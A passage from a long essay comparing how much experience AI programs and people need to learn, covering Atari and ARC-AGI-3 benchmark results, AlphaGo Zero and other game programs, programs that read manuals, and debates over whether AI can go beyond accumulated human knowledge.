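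The post's author replied that the resulting program might be too big for a car's computer. He gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program with a world model, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That is hundreds of times as much driving as a learner gets, but the program would also have to learn from it what a person learns in childhood. He also accepted that researchers are missing a few ideas. The two of them therefore disagree less than the post's title suggests, and mostly about how big the missing ideas are.

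Byrnes also objects to counting imagined practice and repeated reading as reductions in the experience a learner needs. A person who replays a chess game in her head mostly stops paying attention to the world, so rehearsal takes the place of new experience. A program can rehearse millions of times without missing anything. He accepts that such methods are useful when data is scarce, but thinks we can learn little from them about how a brain compares with an AI.

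Whether to count rehearsals as experience depends on the purpose of the comparison. Byrnes includes them, which is right for judging how good the brain's learning method is. A forecast of how many experiments an AI would have to run should leave them out, because a company can buy more computing power for rehearsals, while experiments may take months.

### Programs that learn from little experience

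With the right priors, a program can learn games about as efficiently as people do, in minutes of play. Tsividis and colleagues showed this in 2021, in the same study that scored people and programs on 90 games. Their program started with general ideas of objects, physics, agents and goals. It worked out the rules of each game from what it saw, and used them to plan and to decide what to explore.

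One commenter on the LessWrong post took this as evidence that people learn fast because of their priors rather than a superior learning method. Another replied that the study isn't about deep learning, since the researchers wrote the priors by hand. Both points are fair. The study shows that good priors can be enough in simple games made of distinct objects, but nobody knows how to write equivalent priors for driving or biology.

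Other programs have become more efficient without human priors. The Atari 100K benchmark gives a program 100,000 moves, or 111 minutes of play, in each of 26 Atari games. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) notes that the professional tester who set the human scores practiced for about as long. Results are scaled so that random play scores 0 and the tester scores 1.

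EfficientZero V2, which plans with a learned world model, has a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, according to the LessWrong post. That is a big improvement on the 2017 DDQN, which still trailed people in some games after 920 hours. But a few very high scores raise the mean, and EfficientZero V2 beats the tester in only 15 of the 26 games. It scores about 23,000 in Demon Attack, compared with the tester's 2,000, but only 100 in Private Eye, compared with the tester's 70,000 or so. Frostbite is one of nine games in which the tester still beats every deep learning program in the comparison. The programs do best in games that frequently reward quick reactions, and worst in games that require a long search before any reward.

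Schwarzer and colleagues' program has no world model, but it also exceeded the tester's level on average. It uses a larger neural network and learns more from each move. It updates its network eight times per move, whereas DQN, an early Atari program, did so once every four moves, so it makes 32 times as many updates for the same experience. This supports the post's claim that developers can often save data by using more computing power.

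In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. In the first round, in 2023, the best entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. The tests covered grammar and basic language understanding, so a model could do well without knowing much chemistry or being able to write a program. Many entrants tried training on simpler text first, as one might teach a child, but this brought little improvement. In the 2024 round, entries that used more computing power tended to do better, even though all had the same word limit.

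The grammar children learn therefore no longer looks like something machines can learn only from enormous amounts of text. Training on trillions of tokens does seem to matter for the breadth of a model's knowledge, but no child has that breadth.

### ARC-AGI-3

Atari programs practise a game for hours before anyone scores them. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which consists of 135 games, instead scores players on their first attempt at a new game (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

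The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys. Players should need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, fall and collide, and that some pursue goals. The first level is a tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. A program pressing buttons at random should almost never win the later levels. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and the other 110 are private and harder.

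The foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. It paid them at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level.

This is what the foundation means when it says that people can solve 100% of the games, not that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, and players completed every level in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did.

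The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and a program takes a actions, the program's score for that level is:

(h ÷ a)²

A program that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 1% on the level, and one that never finishes the level scores zero. Later levels have more weight. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a program can reason for any length of time between them.

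In April 2026 the foundation changed the baseline for each level from the second-best player to the median of the players who completed it. A single lucky run had sometimes set a standard that hardly anyone could match. Suppose the second-best player finished a level in 14 actions and the median player in 20. A program that took 28 would score 25% under the old rule and 51% under the new one. The foundation also raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level matters less.

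These changes had little effect on the scores at the time, which were close to zero. The best score in March 2026 was originally 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. In the revised paper, the best score is 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6.

### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official test was holding back OpenAI's models. It described a different harness (the software that connects a model to the games) that kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed the conversation when it grew too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but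 GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons.

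| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| **Low** | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| **Medium** | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| **High** | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| **Extra high** | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| **Maximum** | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected Astra's performance more than the amount of reasoning did. Even at the lowest reasoning setting, Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter harness than it did with the Standard harness at any setting. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models under identical conditions. The Provider Adapter harness is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

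ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This figure comes from the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%, not from the runs that scored 62.7% and 99.9%. On average, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. The baseline leaves out people who failed the level, so the comparison, if anything, favors people.

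Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people, because even a program that solved a game might have to explore far more than a person would. That prediction failed within six months. People still cost less, at about $13 for each game a participant attempted, before bonuses, compared with about $340 a game for the 99.9% run.

Newer models have appeared since. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon as leaders on a different index. Models that come after Astra can barely improve on 99.9%, so only the Standard harness can still separate the best ones.

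Notes from earlier play may also help. *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, by the software company Agno, tested models on the easier public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96% when it first played them and 100% in two of three later runs with notes from earlier play. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model, scored 89% and 96% in its two runs with GPT-5.6's notes. Giving one model another's notes resembles the message chains in the coloured-block games, but Agno didn't list a Gemini run without the notes, so it isn't clear how much they helped.

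### Learning a new task and preparing for it

Astra's results measure how efficiently it learns a new task, but they don't show that it needs less experience than a person overall. Astra is like Ana, who learned to bake bread quickly after baking a hundred cakes. If its training resembled that of other leading models, it had been trained on tens of trillions of tokens before its first game.

Some of that preparation may have been close to the test. ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models had trained on material like its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not the developers intended it. In one test, Gemini 3 correctly named the colours that the puzzles' numbers stood for without being told. Developers could also generate millions of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 for training. This would help less because the private games are deliberately unlike the public ones, but a model could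 still have trained on games similar to a private one. The games also have fixed rules and a definite end, which is rarely true of research or business.

For a company, a large amount of preparation matters less if it is useful for many tasks:

experience per task = (earlier experience ÷ number of tasks) + experience on the task itself

Suppose a model reads 40 trillion tokens and then does a billion different tasks. It has read 40,000 tokens per task. A person who takes in 200 million words and does 10,000 different tasks in her life has taken in 20,000 words per task. These task counts are invented, but they show how a 200,000-fold gap in total data can shrink to a twofold gap per task. Patel makes the same point about cost, since developers train a model once and can then use it in billions of sessions.

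This calculation works only if the earlier experience is relevant. Developers can collect examples of common office tasks in advance, but there may be no examples of a task that nobody has done before, so the model has to learn from its own attempts. Astra learned this way very well in games where an attempt takes seconds and does no harm. Patel says the AI companies plan to automate AI research first, and then have the automated researchers work out how to learn from less data.

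## Game-playing programs trained with and without human knowledge

Engineers can start a neural network from random numbers, show it no human games and measure how well it plays after practice alone. A program that plays only one game is therefore a cleaner test of the practice-only cell than a person like the baker, because no experimenter can take away everything a person has learned from others. It is also a cleaner test than a language model, which could do little without the human text it was trained on.

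### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. There are about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves at a typical turn, so a program can't check every continuation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, dealt with this by first learning from 30 million positions in human expert games and then improving by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, by four games to one.

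The next version used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero (2017), which started by playing random moves against itself. Its neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses these to search through 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At each point in a continuation, it picks the move with the highest value of:

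Q + c × P × √(total tries) ÷ (1 + N)

Q is how well the move has turned out so far in the search, P is the probability the network gave it, N is how often the search has tried it, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried moves from this position 100 times. One move has P = 0.5, Q = 0.1 and 60 tries, which gives it a score of 0.18. Another has P = 0.1, Q = 0 and 3 tries, which gives it a score of 0.25. The search tries the second move next, even though the first has done better so far.

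The search usually finds stronger moves than the network does alone. Training then moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the games' actual results. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. Periodically, the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them.

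Silver and colleagues trained one version for three days and a larger one for about 40 days. The table converts the versions' games into human careers, assuming a professional plays five games a day for twenty years, or 36,500 games.

| | Three-day version | Forty-day version |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play games** | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| **Human careers** | 134 | 795 |
| **Opponent** | AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | AlphaGo Master, a later version |
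| **Result** | Won 100–0 | Won 89–11 |

The two programs also had different neural networks, so the 100–0 win doesn't show that human games were a handicap. To measure the effect of the networks, Silver and colleagues trained four of them on the same set of self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a newer type added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the program's two networks into one added about 600 more. The forty-day AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, so better network design could account for most of the gap.

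DeepMind also trained a network with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves in human games. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. If AlphaGo Zero played its games at an even rate, it needed at most 1.6 million of them, or 45 careers' worth. The human-trained network, however, learned only by imitating people, without practising. The experiment therefore compares the baker's books-only and practice-only cells, and it doesn't show whether human games help a program that also practises.

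AlphaGo Master comes closer to testing that. It had the same type of network, training method and search as AlphaGo Zero, but it began by learning from human games. It won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017, then lost heavily to AlphaGo Zero. A program therefore doesn't need human games to reach the highest level. But learning from human games may not be why Master was weaker, because it also relied on hand-designed features that AlphaGo Zero lacked, and the two may have trained for different lengths of time.

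### Standard sequences found and dropped

Go players usually learn joseki, the standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board, from books and teachers. AlphaGo Zero discovered many of them by itself. After ten hours of training, the corner sequence it played most often included a weak move. After 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, which is common among professionals. Later it switched to a variation that professionals hadn't known.

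AlphaGo Zero's games also went through recognisable stages. After three hours of training it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner, and by 19 hours it had grasped the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. *Learning to Play* (2026) remarks that this progression reminds human players of how they discovered the same joseki (standard corner sequences). But the program didn't always learn things in the order humans do. Beginners learn early about ladders, capturing sequences that can run right across the board, and a teacher can explain one in a few minutes. AlphaGo Zero, which had no teacher, understood ladders only much later in training.

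Since the program had never seen a human game, the joseki it rediscovered are good evidence that this part of the Go tradition reflects the game itself and not just custom. Similarly, the paper planes in separate chains grew more alike because of the task itself, not shared custom. The sequences the program dropped show that the Go tradition was incomplete, even though strong players had been refining it for centuries.

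### A hundred careers or one tradition

AlphaGo Zero learned slowly compared with a single professional, since its three-day run took as many games as 134 professionals would play in twenty years. But professionals inherit joseki, proverbs and annotated games from earlier players, so it is fairer to compare the program with all the players whose games contributed to that knowledge. Silver and colleagues describe human Go knowledge as the product of millions of games over thousands of years. A single generation of 1,000 full-time players (an invented number) would play about 18 million games among themselves in twenty years, counting each game once rather than once per player. That is nearly four times as many as AlphaGo Zero played.

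By that count, AlphaGo Zero may have needed less play than humanity did. The comparison is loose, because only the two players learn from most human games, whereas the program could learn from all of its own. It also looked ahead much further than people can. If its games lasted 200 moves, it examined about 1.6 trillion continuations during the three-day run.

AlphaGo Zero resembles a culture in that each new network starts with everything the previous one had learned, and takes over only if it plays better. In Henrich's terms, every learner copies the best player perfectly, so no skill disappears between generations and even a small improvement lasts. The program had nobody to learn from, but its success shows how much can be gained from accumulating knowledge as well as from learning alone.

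### What people still supplied

AlphaGo Zero used no human knowledge of how to play Go well, but it did rely on other human knowledge. Its designers gave it the exact rules and a way to score finished games. They also matched its network to the grid of the board and used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. The rules were especially valuable because the search uses them to work out what each move would lead to. Without the search, the network had a rating of 3,055, which is 2,130 points below the full program and slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

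The designers could also draw on decades of AI research. Two earlier programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, had also learned from self-play, but they only played like weak amateurs. Much of the later progress came from methods that researchers published in the meantime, including a kind of look-ahead search that they first developed for Go. AlphaGo Zero therefore needed human knowledge about learning, even though it could do without human knowledge about Go.

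A well-chosen hint can still save time. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that Rémi Coulom's Crazy Zero reached a superhuman level on limited hardware, partly because it also learned to predict territory, which speeds up learning considerably. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a program trained without human games or search. It took five months on seven graphics processors to reach about the level of AlphaGo.

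DeepMind soon showed that the approach wasn't specific to Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that used one method to learn chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Chess programs had been beating people for years, but only after their designers had tuned them extensively for chess.

MuZero went further by learning without a description of the rules, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It learned from experience what its moves would lead to. But it still needed games in which a computer enforced the rules and determined the winner. A program can therefore learn a game without being given the rules, as long as it has a reliable way to try moves and see the results.

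### StarCraft and Minecraft

DeepMind used human games to train AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and can see only part of the map. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) reports that AlphaStar first learned to imitate nearly a million human games, which alone made it better than about 84% of ranked players. After further training by self-play, it was better than 99.8% of them. Even during self-play, AlphaStar earned extra reward for following people's opening plans.

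When the team left out the human data in a smaller experiment, the program ended up much weaker than one that had only imitated people. A plan in StarCraft II can take many minutes to produce a result, and a program that starts with random commands will hardly ever carry one out by chance. The experiment shows that human games saved a great deal of training, but it can't show that self-play would fail no matter how long it went on.

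Some programs have learned to work with people without training on human data, even though a partner's habits don't follow from a game's rules. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind program that did well with human partners in the cooking game Overcooked after training only with a varied set of other programs. Another program, also trained without human data, could pick up a new route from a single human demonstration, apparently because practice alone had taught it how to learn from others.

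The evidence from Minecraft is more mixed. Researchers often test programs by having them find a diamond, which requires a long series of tasks, such as gathering wood and making better and better tools. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. OpenAI's program VPT imitated human players in videos and then improved through reinforcement learning, which took nine days on 720 graphics processors. DreamerV3, the program described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), learned without human video in nine days on a single graphics processor. It found a diamond in every training run within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play.

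DreamerV3 had other help, though. Its controls were simpler than VPT's mouse and keyboard, and the researchers changed how blocks break so that it didn't have to hold a key down for a long time. It also earned a reward for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, so people had in effect told it which steps mattered. The 720-fold difference in hardware therefore doesn't measure how much human video helped or hurt.

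Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tested the opposite extreme. Their program, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never played the real game during training. It used the recordings to build a world model and then practised inside that model. The researchers compared it with other programs also trained only on recordings, and each program played 1,000 one-hour games.

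| Program | What it learned from | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| **VPT, without reinforcement learning** | 270,000 hours of YouTube video | Sticks in 53% of games |
| **Gemma 3, adapted to Minecraft** | General text and images, then recorded play | Iron pickaxe in 11% |
| **Dreamer 4** | 2,541 hours of recorded play | Iron pickaxe in 29%, diamond in 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 found a diamond in about seven of its 1,000 games. We can't compare this with DreamerV3's perfect record, which counts training runs that found at least one diamond rather than individual games. Practising in the world model worked better than imitation alone, especially for the items that were hardest to get.

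The program also learned a lot from recordings that didn't show what the players were pressing. When the researchers removed the key presses and mouse movements from all but 100 of the 2,541 hours, the world model still predicted the effects of actions almost as well, keeping 85% of the benefit of the full data by one measure and all of it by another. If this also holds outside games, a robot could learn mostly from ordinary video and need only a small amount of its own experience.

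### Programs that read the manual

Programs can benefit from manuals too, as people did in Frostbite. *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2014) tested this with a program that played the strategy game Civilization II on a small map against the game's built-in opponent. Standard software marked the grammar of the manual's 2,083 sentences. The program then had to learn from simulated play which sentences applied to its situation and which words referred to actions.

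| Version of the program | Games won within 100 steps |
|---|---|
| **Simple, no manual** | 17.3% |
| **Larger network, no manual** | 26.1% |
| **Manual with its words in random order** | 40.3% |
| **Manual** | 53.7% |

The program gains 27.6 percentage points with the manual (53.7 − 26.1), but it gains 14.2 even when the manual is scrambled. It couldn't have learned much strategy from scrambled text, so those 14.2 points probably come from the extra network that came with the text. That leaves 13.4 points, about half the gain, for what the manual explains.

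In full-length games, the program won 65.4% with the manual and 31.5% without it. Branavan and colleagues report no scrambled version for these games, so the 34-point difference probably overstates the value of reading too. (Their 2011 papers gave higher win rates for full games, because a bug crashed the game more often when the program was losing.)

In *Read and Reap the Rewards*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023) used language models to read the manuals of four Atari games. The system used them to determine whether a player should hit each kind of object to win. Depending on the answer, the learning program gained or lost five points of extra reward whenever it touched that kind of object. In three of the games, the researchers withheld the score until the end. Under that condition, using the manual raised the score of an established program called Agent57 from −23 to 0 in Tennis, from 708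 to 1,000 in Ms. Pac-Man and from 2 to 38 in Breakout.

When the games gave points as usual, the manual sped up learning but didn't raise the final scores. Reading seems to have helped most where experience provided little feedback. The programs also didn't have to locate objects on the screen in these three games, because the researchers took the objects' positions from the game's memory.

In *Playing Atari Ball Games with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Huang and Barbu read the Tennis manual themselves, used it to split the game into hitting and waiting, and taught the program basic movements before it played. They report that this greatly accelerated learning.

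NetHack, a dungeon game that is notoriously hard to finish, should be a good test of reading because human players rely heavily on written guides. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro et al., 2022) describes a contest in which no program came close to finishing the game. The best programs with hand-written rules had a median score nearly three times that of the best neural networks, so in NetHack, knowledge that people had put into code still helped more than a program's own practice.

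Language models have presumably read many of the guides, but in 2024 this helped them surprisingly little. In BALROG, a set of game tests by Paglieri and colleagues, the best models made hardly any progress in NetHack. Some ate rotten food while playing, although they could explain when asked that it was dangerous. Language models have since become far better at unfamiliar games, as their ARC-AGI-3 scores show, so we can't infer much from this result about how current models would do.

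### What players learned from the programs

People have also learned from the programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a strong Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the professionals' decisions had changed little for decades, but it rose noticeably after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Players also departed from familiar sequences more often, and their new moves tended to be good. Some of the improvement could come from memorised openings, since moves copied from one program will score well when a similar program judges them.

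Bilalić and colleagues found no such change in elite chess when neural-network engines arrived, perhaps because superhuman chess programs had already been available for many years, whereas AlphaGo was the first superhuman Go program.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people chess concepts directly from AlphaZero. They searched its network for concepts that didn't appear in human games, and picked chess positions to illustrate them. Four top grandmasters looked for the best moves in some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four improved. With so few people and no comparison group, practice could explain part of the gain. Still, the study suggests that examples can pass on knowledge that a program can't put into words, as they do when a craftsman teaches.

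Programs this strong can still have serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a leading program that learned through self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, mostly by setting up positions in which KataGo failed to detect the danger to a large ring of its own stones. Human experts then learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help.

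Self-play gives a program little practice against moves it would never make itself. Training on human games might not have helped, because people seldom make such moves either. Still, the result suggests that a program can beat every champion without understanding everything they understand.

### When human knowledge was dispensable

Go has three features that let AlphaGo Zero learn without human games. Its rules are exact, so a computer can simulate them perfectly. Games can be played quickly, and the three-day training run averaged 19 a second. Every game also ends with a clear result. If each of the run's 4.9 million games had instead been a one-week laboratory experiment, 1,000 laboratories would have needed 94 years to complete them.

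StarCraft II also has exact rules and clear results, and computers can run many matches at once, but AlphaStar still depended on human games. A fourth condition seems to be that a learner can get from beginner to expert through small improvements that each bring some success. In Go, a program that plays slightly less randomly wins slightly more often. In StarCraft II or Minecraft, a program may gain almost nothing until it has completed a long plan. Human games, rewards for intermediate steps and manuals all help a program reach that point.

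In board games, programs trained without human data soon matched those trained with it, as the individual-learner hypothesis predicted. The results across all the games fit the accumulated-knowledge hypothesis better, because training from scratch worked mainly where trials were easy to run. StarCraft II shows that easy trials aren't always enough. However, the set of games is small, and researchers tend to choose games that suit their methods.

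### How to measure what human knowledge is worth

In nearly all these cases, the programs with and without human knowledge also differed in other ways. A better experiment would use one system and one task, and vary text and trials separately. Researchers could invent a game, let people play it for several months and have the best players write a guide. They would then train identical copies of a program with the guide, with a scrambled guide or with no guide. Each copy would get the same computing power, and the researchers would test it after different numbers of trials. The results might look like this, with invented scores out of 100:

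| Trials | No guide | Scrambled guide | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **1,000** | 5 | 5 | 35 |
| **100,000** | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| **10 million** | 90 | 90 | 85 |

In this example, the guide alone adds 10 points and 1,000 trials alone add 5, but together they add 35, so the joint term is 20 points. The guide also replaces a lot of practice, because a program needs 1,000 trials to score 35 with it and 100,000 without it. But after 10 million trials, the program with the guide scores slightly lower than the one without it, perhaps because following the guide led it to explore less.

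That pattern would mean that human knowledge gives a program a head start but isn't necessary for reaching a high level. If the programs without the guide levelled off at 60 instead, the guide would be providing something that 10 million trials couldn't. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with rarer rewards or longer trials to see when one pattern replaces the other.

The main difficulty is that a program must be able to read before it can use a guide, and the text used to teach it to read would contain a great deal of other human knowledge. The researchers could add a program trained without any text. It couldn't use the guide, but they could use its scores to estimate how much general reading helps with a game that no earlier text describes.

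Branavan and colleagues came closest to running this experiment. Their program's win rate rose roughly linearly with the fraction of the manual it was given. They also varied the number of simulated continuations at each step from 100 to 500. For the same computing time, the program with the manual won far more often than those without it. But 500 continuations is very few by AlphaGo Zero's standards, so nobody knows whether the programs without the manual would eventually have caught up.

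## Whether AI can exceed accumulated human knowledge

Go players had refined their game for centuries before a program overtook them by practising against itself for a few days. Whether AI can repeat that in mathematics, biology or engineering depends on where new knowledge comes from once a system has read everything people have written. Most people in this debate agree that new knowledge requires trials, but they disagree about how many are needed, how long each one takes, and whether a language model is the right kind of program to learn from them.

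### Does a shortage of data limit every learner?

*Limits to Learning*, a post on the LessWrong forum, presents a version of the accumulated-knowledge hypothesis that is close to the most extreme. According to the post, people and chimpanzees hardly differ in individual intelligence, and almost every clever thing people do is copied. Einstein could draw on Maxwell's equations, Riemann's geometry and the results of the Michelson-Morley experiment, and if he had died as a baby, somebody else would probably have combined them a few years later. An AI could likewise absorb all of human culture but would have to find anything new by trial and error.

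The post treats AlphaGo Zero as an exception because self-play gave it practically unlimited data. Outside such games, a system that thinks faster about the same data gets diminishing returns. Physicists could once find new effects in their back yards, but now they need experiments that cost billions of dollars. The post also includes a hypothetical choice between having an IQ of 200 and having immediate access to all the research papers of the next fifty years.

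The papers are probably the better choice, but they took millions of people fifty years to produce, so the comparison favours data. It is weak evidence about what a company could achieve by running a million copies of a clever model.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that every learner needs data to the claim that none can get far with less data than people need. GPT-6 Astra finished unfamiliar games in about half as many moves as people. One commenter on the post objected that some people are far better than others at copying ideas and putting them to new uses. The author replied that even John von Neumann, one of the quickest mathematicians of the twentieth century, didn't cure his own cancer or think of putting wheels on his suitcase. But von Neumann was one person, and we can't infer from his career what a large number of von Neumanns could do together.

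François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural-network software, made a related argument in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". The essay disputes the idea that an AI could design a better AI, which would design a better one still, until the result was far beyond us. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his main evidence that billions of human brains have existed and none has designed an intelligence greater than itself. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces his explanation that human intelligence is mostly in our civilisation and that our environment, not our brain, is now the bottleneck.

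Chollet's count of brains is evidence against a lone program improving itself in isolation, but not against a large group of programs that have access to human records, run experiments and share the results. The group is much closer to how civilisation developed. No single person starting from nothing has built an airliner, yet thousands of people with tools and records from earlier generations build them every year.

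### Language models as a way of passing on culture

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, object to calling language models agents. They compare the models with writing, print and markets, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, but people don't consider it intelligent. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter likewise draws on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, describes language models as a new form of information retrieval.

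They also give a statistical reason to expect trouble with new problems. Training a model to do well on average makes it most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare ones. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that a model may give no sign when a situation is unlike those in its training data.

That reason applies best to a model that has only learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning changes what the training rewards. If a developer rewards every valid proof, an unusual proof gets the same reward as a familiar one. The model can then get better at producing things that are rare or absent in its training text, as long as the training process can detect when it succeeds.

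Farrell and colleagues also say that some abilities belong only to agents, such as acting on a changing world, building a model of it and revising that model as evidence comes in. In March 2025 they considered AI systems very far from this, though they conceded that nothing in principle prevents a machine from having these abilities. Astra has since worked out the rules of over a hundred unfamiliar games by trying things, which takes a simple version of the same abilities.

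Even a technology that only retrieves existing human knowledge might outperform every individual. Farrell and colleagues think large models could find patterns across that knowledge that no single person has seen.

### Rewards from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, argue that AI systems have nearly used up the human data that could still improve them. They argue that further progress will come mainly from the systems' own trials.

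Silver and Sutton think the source of the reward matters as much as the number of trials. Developers often train a language model by having people judge its answers before anyone has acted on them, so the model can't learn a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the consequences of what the model does. People can still supply these rewards if they experience the result, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tastes rather than guessing from the recipe.

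Silver and Sutton argue that an AI trained only on the thought of its time would inherit that time's mistakes. A model trained 5,000 years ago might have explained the physical world by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each of these explanations by making predictions and running experiments. *Limits to Learning* makes almost exactly the same argument, except that Silver and Sutton expect AI systems to do the experiments and become superhuman as a result.

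Their best example outside games is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated another 100 million itself, using a proof-checking program to determine which ones worked. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Although it generated a thousand times as many proofs as it was given, we can't tell from that ratio how far it would have got without the human ones.

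Silver and Sutton say the world is full of usable rewards, including exam results, energy consumption, sales and heart rate. Many of these are slow, noisy or easy to satisfy in the wrong way. They suggest using carbon dioxide measurements to reward a system that tries to reduce global warming, but one system's effect on the atmosphere would be hard to detect for years. A fitness assistant rewarded for the number of steps a user takes could encourage someone with a broken ankle to walk. Silver and Sutton propose letting users correct the reward as they go, which would help more with the fitness assistant's reward than with the carbon dioxide one.

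They acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered simulations with exact rewards but didn't go on to solve open-ended problems. Silver has since started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to try again without pretraining or any human data. Sequoia Capital, its investor, describes the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Success outside games would be strong evidence for the individual-learner hypothesis, but an investor's description isn't evidence that the plan will work.

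### Do people learn by imitation?

Sutton goes further than the paper he wrote with Silver. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel suggested that language models could be a starting point, since pretraining gives them sensible first attempts that experience could improve. Sutton disagreed, saying that such a starting point, or prior, has to be a first guess about some truth, and that a model that only predicts text has no goal and gets no feedback on whether its output was right.

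Patel argued that a model that had just won a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad evidently had the goal of solving problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because it means working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world.

With that answer, Sutton concedes part of his case. Once a developer rewards correct proofs, there is a truth for the pretrained model to make first guesses about, so pretraining can serve as a prior in mathematics by his own definition. It could do the same in chemistry if the system got results back from a laboratory. What remains is the practical question of how many experiments the text saves.

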